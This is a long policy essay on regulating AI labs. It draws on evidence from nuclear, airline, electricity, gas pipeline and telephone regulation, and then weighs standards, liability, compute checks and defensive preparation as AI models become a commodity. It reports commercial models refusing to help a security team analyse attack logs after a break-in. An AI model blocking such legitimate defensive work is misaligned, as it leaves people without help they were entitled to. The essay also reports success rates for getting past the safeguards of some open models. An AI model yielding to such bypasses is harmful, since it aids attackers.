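Governments have little experience supervising frontier AI labs, but they have regulated power plants, airlines and telephone companies for generations, and economists have measured some of the results. Much of the best evidence comes from after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling prices in several industries but kept its safety agencies. Researchers could then test whether price regulation had been preventing accidents.

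Engineers in these industries already understood the main hazards, such as cracked pipes and failing engines, and knew how to test for them. AI regulators don't have that advantage, so findings about how companies respond to financial incentives apply to AI better than findings that depend on an inspector knowing what to look for.

### Nuclear plants that left rate regulation

Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that earned market prices for their power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety at the sold reactors with safety at those that stayed under rate regulation, before and after the sales. A nationwide trend would affect both groups, so if safety changed differently at the sold reactors, the sales were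 probably the cause.

Safety seems to have improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that generation also rose by about 10 percentage points, which gave the reactors more chances for something to go wrong.

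Hausman suspects that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because a shutdown cost them more. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs would lose its owner $480,000 for each day out of service, plus the cost of any repairs. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for the replacement power, so it had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

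The improvement may not be real, though. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, in the same journal. Neither side found that safety got worse, which is the more important result for anyone who expects price regulation to prevent accidents. But none of these measures directly captures the risk of a meltdown.

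Hausman's explanation also depends on a strong safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant. A suspendable license could give an AI lab a similar incentive. A lab selling at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would lose about $185 million a day if all its sales stopped. But a malfunctioning reactor often has to shut down anyway, while OpenAI's products kept running throughout the Hugging Face break-in, so an AI lab would lose money only if the regulator found out and acted. Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs, and a lab running out of money might cut its safety work for the same reason.

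### Airlines after 1978

Congress voted in 1978 to end federal control of domestic air fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its safety rules. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reports that accidents per million departures kept falling afterward, at about the pace predicted by the 1955–1977 trend. Deregulation therefore doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous, but it doesn't explain the improvement either.

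Equipment failures caused a smaller share of the established airlines' accidents after deregulation, which suggests that the airlines did not save money on maintenance. Rose describes research by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, who found that between 1970–78 and 1979–85 these airlines' accident rate fell by 54 percent, and their rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent. Another study, of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, found that the airlines waited longer between visits to the repair shop after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

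The record of new airlines is less comforting. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated the risk of death for a passenger on a US domestic jet flight:

| Airlines | Period | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established before deregulation | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| 19 new entrants | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

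Only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, one each, so the last figure is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, bad luck could have inflated it almost fivefold. Even if it did, passengers on the new airlines would have faced nearly three times the risk of passengers on the old ones.

Newcomers to AI may also be less careful or less experienced than the established labs. If so, a law that exempts small developers will leave some of the danger unregulated. But a small AI company with a weak model may be unable to cause a catastrophe however careless it is, whereas the airlines all faced a similar hazard on each flight.

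Financial pressure also affected safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. An airline that raised its operating margin from 5 to 10 percent could expect about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year, and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. Higher profits had no clear safety benefit at the largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because FAA inspectors watched them more closely.

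This result supports the worry that a price war among AI labs would reduce spending on safety. But it is a poor argument for protecting their profits, because safety standards address the problem more directly. Fares would have to rise by over 5 percent to raise the airline's margin by those five points, and nothing would oblige the airline to spend the extra money on safety.

Deregulation also made flights cheaper, which drew some travelers out of their cars, a far more dangerous way to travel. One study estimated that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought the estimate implausibly large, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

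The same reasoning applies to an AI license. If the license makes a model with strong safeguards expensive or delays its release, some users will switch to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. A regulator that counted only the harm from licensed models would miss the harm from this switch.

### Price caps and longer blackouts

Removing price regulation didn't noticeably harm safety in nuclear power or aviation, but changing the form of regulation made electricity supply less reliable. In the 1990s, many US states replaced traditional rate regulation with price caps and other incentive plans, which let companies keep some of what they saved. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010) studied how this affected electricity distribution between 1993 and 1999.

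Kwoka and Ter-Martirosyan found that under incentive plans, companies spent less on operations and maintenance, and the average outage lasted nearly 115 minutes longer, though outages didn't become significantly more frequent. Their explanation is that equipment failures are only partly within a company's control, while the speed of repair depends on having enough crews and spare parts ready. The results appear in Competition Economists Group's *Empirical studies on the impacts of economic regulation* (2012), a review written for a New Zealand network company.

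Plans that included explicit quality standards avoided the longer outages. Massachusetts, for example, adopted a scheme in 2001 that scored companies on eight measures, including outages, customer service and workplace safety. A company could gain or lose up to 2 percent of its revenue depending on its score. For an AI lab earning revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $1.4 billion a year.

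Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2024) covers 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. Outages became shorter and less frequent after regulators introduced financial incentives for quality. In Norway, a similar scheme had little effect at first, possibly because service was already good.

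Telephone companies responded differently. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) found that US companies under incentive regulation installed new lines faster and had fewer reported faults, but took longer to fix them. One likely reason for the better results is that telephone companies also sold services in competitive markets, where a bad reputation would lose them customers. AI labs face the same risk, so they have good reason to keep their chatbots fast and available even without a quality standard.

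Standards for catastrophic risk would be harder to write, because loss of control is much harder to measure than a blackout. A Dutch government survey of network industries found that companies improved the aspects of reliability that regulators rewarded, but other aspects didn't necessarily improve. A price-capped AI lab might likewise meet targets for outages and response times by moving staff away from safety research that nobody measures.

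### San Bruno

The worst failures of utility regulation have involved safety rather than prices. On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) ruptured under a residential street in San Bruno, California. The gas caught fire and destroyed 38 homes. The accident caused eight deaths and 58 injuries, according to the *Testimony of the Honorable Deborah A.P. Hersman*, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

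PG&E was a fully regulated monopoly. The same agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, set its rates and enforced pipeline safety.

NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) traced the accident to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. Workers could have seen the flaw at the time. The flaw grew for 54 years until poorly planned electrical work at a gas terminal raised the pressure and the pipe burst. PG&E's inspection program should have found the weak section but didn't. After the rupture, the company took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because the line had no automatic or remotely controlled valves.

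A pressure test would probably have revealed the defect, but state and federal rules exempted existing pipelines from testing. The commission had also failed to notice that PG&E's inspection program was inadequate. According to NBC Bay Area (2011), Hersman said that PG&E had "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight" and that regulators had placed "a blind trust" in the companies they oversaw.

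Two earlier PG&E accidents, a 1981 gas leak in San Francisco and a 2008 explosion in Rancho Cordova, had exposed some of the same weaknesses as the San Bruno explosion, including bad records and slow emergency responses. In *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the head of the state commission, the NTSB concluded that San Bruno might not have happened if PG&E had learned from those accidents.

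Investigators also disagreed about PG&E's spending. Auditors working for the commission found that PG&E had diverted tens of millions of dollars from pipeline maintenance, according to KPBS (2013). PG&E disputed some of the auditors' findings. Brattle, a consultancy that testified in the case, found in its *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that the gas business had spent at least as much as the commission had authorized over 12 years. But the commission's safety staff and PG&E agreed that the business had earned over $400 million more than its allowed return between 1997 and 2010, according to a legal brief on file at the CPUC (2013).

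Brattle could be right even if PG&E earned the extra $400 million, because PG&E's revenue may have exceeded the forecasts. In that case, approved spending was a poor guide to safety, since PG&E might have spent every approved dollar and still left the weak pipe in the ground.

The dispute also shows that a utility may not spend all the money its customers pay for safety work. A commission usually fixes prices until the next rate case. In the meantime, a company that spends less on operations than the commission expected can keep the difference. Mapes, Springett and Little (2023) call this a perverse incentive that can have disastrous consequences, and argue that regulators should treat it mainly as a problem with how they set rates. If a commission allowed an AI lab $2 billion a year for testing and monitoring and the lab spent $1.5 billion, the lab would keep the other $500 million. The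 commission could prevent this by making the lab refund any safety money it didn't spend.

San Bruno is a discouraging precedent for AI because the hazard was familiar. Engineers had known for decades how to pressure-test a pipe, but regulators exempted this one. An AI law could repeat the mistake by exempting models released before it took effect, since an old model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or connects it to thousands of other models.

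Stronger penalties came only after people had died. In 2015 the commission ordered PG&E to pay $1.6 billion, and the next year a federal jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety laws and obstructing the NTSB's investigation.

### How the Civil Aeronautics Board treated newcomers

Before deregulation, an airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to carry passengers on scheduled flights between states. To get one, it had to show that it was fit to provide the service and that "public convenience and necessity" required the service. The second test let established airlines argue at the hearing that the public already had enough flights.

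Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies from outside the scheduled domestic industry applied to join it, and the board approved none of them. World Airways, an experienced charter airline, applied in 1967 to offer cheap flights between New York and Los Angeles. After more than six years, the board dismissed the application because the evidence had become stale. Continental, an established airline, also waited eight years for permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, and got it only after a federal court intervened.

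The board did let small local airlines serve minor routes. On flights within California, which the board did not control, Pacific Southwest Airlines charged roughly half what regulated airlines charged for similar distances elsewhere. The board's policy had little to do with safety, since the FAA decided separately whether an airline could operate safely.

An AI license that required a lab to prove the public needed another model would have the same flaw. A license based only on danger would give rivals less to object to, though they could still exaggerate a newcomer's risks. Delay might also do more harm in AI, because a model held back for six months may be out of date, whereas an airline can still fly a route after a six-year wait.

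But opening an industry doesn't guarantee that new companies will survive. Most of the 19 new airlines that Barnett and Higgins studied had gone out of business by 1991. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which aimed to create competition in telephone and cable service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took more than 100 actions to carry out the law, but the industry consolidated again, and much of AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up, recombined. McNish argues that the deregulation of the 1990s confirmed that some assets are natural monopolies.

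### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and the government designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. He used the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example. A government can subsidize companies, keep out their competitors, hold back substitutes for their products or help them fix prices, and politicians get votes and money in return.

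Companies usually win contests over rules that block new competitors because each company has more at stake than each customer. Suppose such a rule is worth $100 million a year to five companies and costs 100 million customers $1 each. Each company gains $20 million, so it can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while few customers will write a letter to save a dollar.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, while farmers with trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and also where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This is evidence that interest groups influence regulation, but not that the regulated industry always wins.

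Airline deregulation does not fit Stigler's theory well, because Congress passed it even though most of the big airlines opposed it. In 1976, his colleague Sam Peltzman had already proposed a revised version in which politicians balance the industry's wishes against those of its customers, and neither side gets everything it wants.

Regulated companies can also benefit from lenient supervision. Emails that came to light in 2014 showed that PG&E executives had lobbied state commission officials over which judge would hear a major gas rate case. The danger was that the commission would be too easy on PG&E. It had not kept rivals out to please the company, since no one wanted to build a second set of gas pipes.

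Both kinds of capture are possible in AI, and fixing one can make the other worse. An agency may approve a dangerous model because it fears blocking competition, or try to prevent a disaster by requiring so much testing that only the largest labs can afford it.

### What regulation did to innovation at AT&T

Until 1984, AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and the modern solar cell. A regulated monopoly can support excellent research because customers help pay for it and no rival can undercut the company while it waits for results. AT&T was much less willing to let other companies improve its network.

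AT&T's published terms barred customers from attaching any equipment the company hadn't supplied. The rule covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a call. Its manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955 because it found that the cup made voices harder to understand. A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956, noting that callers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the phone.

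The next big dispute was over the Carterfone, which connected telephone calls to two-way radios. In 1968, the FCC ruled that AT&T's ban on such devices was unlawful. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device before they could attach other companies' equipment. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with AT&T in 1970 that badly designed equipment could harm the network, but thought that testing equipment against technical standards could prevent this. In 1975, the FCC adopted a system under which any manufacturer could register equipment that met published standards. Answering machines, fax machines and modems from many companies followed. The historian Mark Clark discovered that Bell Labs had built an answering machine in the 1930s, but AT&T kept it off the market.

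The FCC's solution is a precedent for making AI labs publish the requirements customers must meet to use restricted models. But engineers could write a standard that covered nearly everything that might go wrong with a telephone, while vetting customers also means judging their intentions.

The best measurement of AT&T's effect on other inventors comes from an antitrust settlement. In 1949, the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree that left the company intact but made it license all 7,820 of its existing patents, about 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, for free. The decree also largely confined AT&T to regulated communications, which kept it out of the commercial computer business.

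Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. New patents must cite the earlier inventions they build on, so the team counted how often other companies cited Bell's patents before and after the decree, and compared this with citations to similar patents from other owners. Inventions building on Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent, mostly because of young and small companies.

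All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Within the industry, AT&T still controlled the network and bought its equipment from Western Electric, so an inventor with a free license had few customers. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that free patents did little for companies that AT&T could still shut out. This supports the Vanderbilt writers' case for nondiscrimination rules or separation.

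The 17 percent figure probably doesn't apply to AI. Anyone could read Bell's patents, but only licensees could use the inventions. AI labs protect their most valuable methods mainly through secrecy, so an equivalent order would have to make them disclose those methods or share their models' weights. That could help rivals more than the 1956 decree did, but it could also help people who want to build dangerous models.

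Price caps also have a mixed record on innovation. British electricity distributors nearly doubled their labor productivity between 1990 and 1998, after privatization and price caps. But Competition Economists Group reports that spending on research and development fell in Britain's price-capped water industry, and a government review recommended a special fund for it. A company that must hand its savings back to customers at the next price review has little reason to begin research that takes ten years to pay off. AI research often pays off sooner, though the most ambitious safety research may not.

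### Are the AI labs asking for protection?

Critics now accuse the leading AI labs of seeking the kind of regulation Stigler described. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The labs say they want rules because their models could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, or could escape human control. Like Insull, they could be right about the problem and still want rules that suit them. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using the example of bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the bans brought them customers.

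Motives are hard to prove, so it makes more sense to examine what the labs ask for. A lab that wanted protection from newcomers would favor rules that heavily burdened small companies, while a lab that wanted lenient supervision would favor rules it could largely write itself.

| Provision | What a self-interested lab would want | What the labs proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers | The same expensive duties as large ones | Anthropic would exempt companies below its revenue and research-spending thresholds |
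| Power to block a release | None over its own models | Anthropic would allow it, though its later draft seems narrower; OpenAI's blueprint would not |
| Safety standards | Written by the labs | OpenAI's blueprint largely takes this approach |
| State laws | Replaced by a weaker federal law | OpenAI wants a federal override of state frontier-safety rules, but also asked California to strengthen its law |

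Anthropic's proposal would regulate Anthropic but exempt most newcomers, so it looks unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board. OpenAI's blueprint raises more concern about lenient supervision than about blocked competition. These comparisons are inconclusive, since Congress could later lower a threshold, and a large lab may support strict rules because it expects to meet them more easily than its main rivals.

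Even honest regulation can favor large companies if compliance costs about the same for everyone. If testing, audits and lawyers cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 percent of revenue at a lab earning $68 billion, but half the revenue of a startup earning $100 million. Exempting small companies would solve this problem, but it would also exempt small labs with dangerous models. A better compromise would be to test every sufficiently capable model and have the government pay for small developers' tests.

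Brookings instead proposes an independent expert agency. The agency would first require the companies that control computing power, models and distribution to offer them on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, with exceptions for national security and safety. It would then oversee safety and other effects. The access requirement would help rivals, so it makes sense as protection against capture by a few incumbents. Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which states that donors don't influence its work.

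Safety inspections don't require an open market. A government inspector can examine a model that no competitor may use, as bank examiners do with confidential accounts, and dangerous models may need this arrangement. Brookings also argues that safety oversight is impossible without openness, because nobody can audit systems they can't see or test, but this confuses access for inspectors with access for competitors.

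Deadlines would prevent the delays that World Airways suffered. A licensing agency could have 60 days to approve a model or explain its refusal in writing. If it missed the deadline, an independent panel could make the decision, since automatic approval might let a dangerous model through. The law could also forbid the agency to consider whether a new model would hurt existing companies.

The regulator shouldn't also promote the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two roles in 1974. The Commerce Department, which houses the federal AI testing center, exists largely to help American business.

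San Bruno is a good argument for a separate investigator. The NTSB didn't regulate PG&E and had no decisions of its own to defend, so it could blame the state commission as well as the company. An AI licensing agency would have a reason to play down a disaster caused by a model it had approved.

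## What should policy do if AI models become a commodity?

Inspections, licenses and price formulas are useful only if the government can find the companies that matter and make them obey. This is fairly easy while a few labs run the best models on their own servers. It gets harder as models become a commodity, and how much harder depends on which of three markets develops.

In a lasting oligopoly, a few companies stay so far ahead that their customers don't consider anyone else's model good enough. In a full commodity market, dozens of suppliers match even the newest abilities almost at once. In a split market, a few companies lead, and others offer cheap models with comparable abilities some months later.

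Late 2026 looks most like the split market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price. Open models are also becoming more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. By August 2026, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

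| Tool | Lasting oligopoly | Full commodity market | Split market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price control | Has a purpose, though the right price is hard to set | Pointless, because rivals keep prices near cost | Pointless for older abilities; for the newest, followers soon end any overcharging |
| Equal-access and notice rules for models | Useful, because customers can't switch | Mostly unnecessary, because they can | Useful to customers who need the newest model |
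| License for the leading labs | Strong, because there are few labs to watch | Weak, because unlicensed suppliers offer the same abilities | Delays the spread of a dangerous ability until copies arrive |
| Minimum standards for every supplier | Easy to enforce | Necessary, but hard to enforce abroad | Necessary once followers reach dangerous abilities |
| Liability and insurance | Strong, because the labs can pay | Weak against poor, foreign or anonymous suppliers | Strong against leaders, weak against many followers |
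| Rules on uses | Work on law-abiding users | Work equally well, because the choice of model doesn't matter | Work equally well, for the same reason |
| Duties on cloud and chip companies | A useful second check | Useful while dangerous models need a data center | Useful against the largest copies |
| Preparing society's defenses | Useful in case someone steals a model | Essential | Most urgent before the copies arrive |

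### What commoditization takes away

The case for price control disappears first. If twenty companies sell equivalent models near cost, a price ceiling above the market price changes nothing, and one below it drives suppliers out. Market power could persist in chips and cloud computing, where the case for utility rules was already stronger.

Supervision also becomes more expensive because there are more developers to supervise. A government could keep permanent examiners at five labs, but the OECD had counted 47 developers of language models by April 2026, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it becomes another developer.

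A third loss is the power to recall a model. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model itself. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that misuse becomes harder to trace. But open weights and commoditization are separate developments. If fifty companies sold interchangeable closed models, each could still withdraw its own.

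Finally, commoditization removes the profits that could pay for safety. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which the world economy grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four leading AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year, roughly 15 times Walmart's revenue. But competition from one another and from cheap followers has cut their profit margins to about 1 percent, similar to those of American grocery stores, so each company makes $100 billion a year in profit.

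Each company's $100 billion profit is small relative to its $9.9 trillion in costs. If safety research raised those costs by 1 percent and the company couldn't pass the increase on, it would lose nearly all its profit. At today's scale, the hypothetical lab with $55 billion in sales would earn $550 million at a 1 percent margin. If it alone spent another $2 billion a year on testing, it would lose $1.45 billion.

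Goldstein and Salib offer the scenario as one possibility, chosen because it is surprising. They think it could reduce inequality, because investors would earn poor returns while most of the benefits of AI went to everyone else, unless another monopoly in the supply chain captured the money. The scenario has only four leading companies, so thin margins don't always mean there are too many labs to supervise. Officials could inspect all four, but they couldn't rely on any of them to pay for expensive precautions that its rivals skipped.

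### Standards for every supplier

If every supplier has to meet the same standard, competition doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. All the labs would pay for testing and could pass most of the cost on to customers, with little effect on anyone's profit. Governments already regulate food and electrical appliances this way, and both industries have many suppliers.

ARI's proposed federal standards would cover only large developers. In a commodity market, standards would have to apply based on what a model can do, regardless of who made it. Regulators could run a cheap screening test on every new model and reserve the expensive tests for those that did well at, say, breaking into computer systems.

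For open-weight models, officials would also have to test what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI did something similar before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025, retraining them for harmful purposes and measuring the results. The safeguards on some open models are very weak. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, while the same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's maker, Zhipu AI. But AISI found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but then usually complied when the testers asked again.

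Safeguards can be worth requiring even if they can be removed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can remove them, from opportunists, who mostly won't bother. Safeguards are worthwhile if the harm from the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the value of the legitimate work they obstruct.

Refusals by AI models can obstruct legitimate work, as happened after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's security team wanted AI help in analyzing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. A good standard would therefore require suppliers to give verified emergency responders a way around such refusals.

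Foreign suppliers are the biggest regulatory gap. The U.S. government can't fine a Chinese lab that does no business in the United States, and Chinese rules for public AI services give the Chinese government no way to recall weights that people abroad have downloaded. Mozilla reports that the U.S. government debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it.

In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This might discourage companies from relying on those models while avoiding a new restriction that could anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure could reduce dependence on a foreign supplier, but it would not reduce misuse, because criminals would not comply. A ban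 would not reduce misuse either, and could have deprived Hugging Face of the model that helped it.

The exemption for open models in the White House's testing framework may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") cites people familiar with the framework who said that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped. By then, anyone could have downloaded the weights, so a useful review has to happen before they are published.

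### Liability and insurance

Liability law doesn't require officials to know in advance what a safe model looks like. It makes suppliers pay for the harm they cause and leaves them to work out how to avoid it. Commey describes the incentive with a simple formula:

supplier's payoff from a release = profit − (share of the harm it pays for × total harm)

If a lab expects to gain $50 million from publishing a model that will do $200 million of harm to other people, it will publish unless it has to pay for more than a quarter of the harm. When nobody can sue successfully, the lab pays for none of it. Some labs publish models to win users or to undercut a competitor's product, so the gain can be large even when the model is free.

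Commey points out that labs can also keep models closed when they should release them. A lab that keeps its model closed collects subscription revenue, while the harm falls on defenders who can't use the model. Stricter liability would reduce careless releases but could also lead labs to keep more of these models closed.

In a commodity market, many suppliers would be unable to pay for a serious accident. Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. Owners of American nuclear reactors have to buy private insurance and share among themselves the cost of any accident that exceeds that coverage. A similar pool of AI suppliers could pay victims even if the responsible company went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the models they covered.

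But reactor owners are few and easy to identify, and the government can close their plants if they don't pay. A group that posts weights anonymously can ignore the scheme. Insurers also have almost no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Liability would probably work best on companies that host open models for paying customers, because they can be identified and have assets and a business to lose. This would resemble product liability for shops that sell imported goods.

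### Rules on uses

Lawmakers could also regulate what people do with models instead of the models themselves. Such rules would work better than any other kind if models become a commodity, because they apply whichever model is used. A bank required to explain why it refused a loan has the same duty whether it uses a frontier model, a free copy or no AI at all. Much of the worst conduct, such as identity fraud, is already illegal.

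Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on businesses that use AI can burden the economy more than rules on developers do. Thousands of businesses have to study and document their own uses of AI. Some will decide not to use it, so developers eventually lose customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the EU AI Act and a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as examples of such rules.

Their objection matters more in a commodity market, where cheap models may be part of nearly every product. It is a good reason to regulate particular decisions in lending, hiring or medicine rather than every use of AI. Rules on uses also do little to stop someone who already intends to commit mass murder, so governments need to make such attacks harder to carry out.

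### Chips and cloud computing

Free models still need computers. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized AI chips. Few criminals own that many, so most would have to rent them from cloud companies, which could check customers' identities, limit suspicious accounts and look for signs of attacks. ControlAI and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator propose identity checks. Commey lists them among a cloud provider's options, along with credentialed emergency access for people responding to an attack.

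The main weakness of such duties is that the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Controls on chips can limit how many companies build frontier systems, because building them takes an enormous cluster. A fixed ability may need such a cluster when it first appears, but a couple of years later it can often run on a gaming computer.

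Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which bomb makers need less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls have been at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, though they have still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

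Judging by prices, AI seems to be moving in the direction Toner describes. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 in computing with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model didn't get as far, and the test network had no active defenders. But a cloud company will find it hard to notice a customer who spends so little. Checks on cloud customers are therefore worth having for the newest and largest models, but officials should expect them to lose their value for each ability as it becomes cheap.

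### Preparing society's defenses

If a dangerous ability will eventually reach everyone, the remaining option is to make it less harmful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for more such work to complement restrictions on the models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends that, for open-weight models, defenses be built while the threats are still comparatively limited, in addition to regulating the models.

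Toner calls the time between the arrival of a frontier model and that of widely available copies an "adaptation buffer". Governments would use it to help power companies and hospitals improve their security, put the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against biological threats, they could require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, expand disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner stresses that these are examples from someone who is not an expert in either field. Many of these measures would also help against threats unrelated to AI.

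Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that it is already too late to rely on restricting access to AI's hacking abilities. It agrees with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, that organizations have to prepare because governments can no longer reserve these abilities for well-meaning users.

Defenses have to keep pace with the models, though. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that the effect of an open release on risk depends partly on whether defenses improve and spread faster than attackers gain access to better models. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. The buffer is also meant to address misuse, and Toner is much less hopeful that societies could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control.

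AI companies with 1 percent margins won't buy protective equipment for the public, and no single hospital gets the full benefit of stopping an epidemic, so taxpayers would have to cover most of the cost. A levy on AI companies' sales would raise money even when profits were thin. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, a 0.1 percent levy on the four leading companies' sales would bring in $40 billion a year.

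### How much time does licensing the leader gain?

In the split market, licensing the leading labs can keep a dangerous ability from the public only until someone outside the licensing system offers it. If copies arrive L months after the frontier model, the license delays public access by at most about L months, and its value depends on how long that is and what people do in the meantime.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a short and a long value for L. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked up the model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Ergo's longer lag doesn't give defenders extra time against the abilities that Kimi already offers, so the two figures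 are more useful as examples of how a follower's timing could vary.

The lag is probably longer for hacking. AISI found in July that the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months during most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, a newer model, six to seven months behind on another index.

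Those months protect people only if defenders finish their work in time. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. Let μ be the number of times a year that a typical defender could deploy a new protection, so that deployment takes 1/μ years on average. Let λ be the yearly rate at which capable attackers get the ability by some other route, such as stealing the model. With L in years,

chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)L))

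The first part is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if both had unlimited time. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the copy arrives. Commey derived the formula for a lab that plans to publish its own model after a delay, but it applies equally when another company's release ends the delay.

The table uses Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95, which means attackers need a little over a year on average to find another route.

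| Average time to deploy a protection | Copy arrives after 64 days | Copy arrives after 175 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 92% |
| About 5 months (Commey's baseline) | 33% | 59% |
| 1 year | 15% | 31% |

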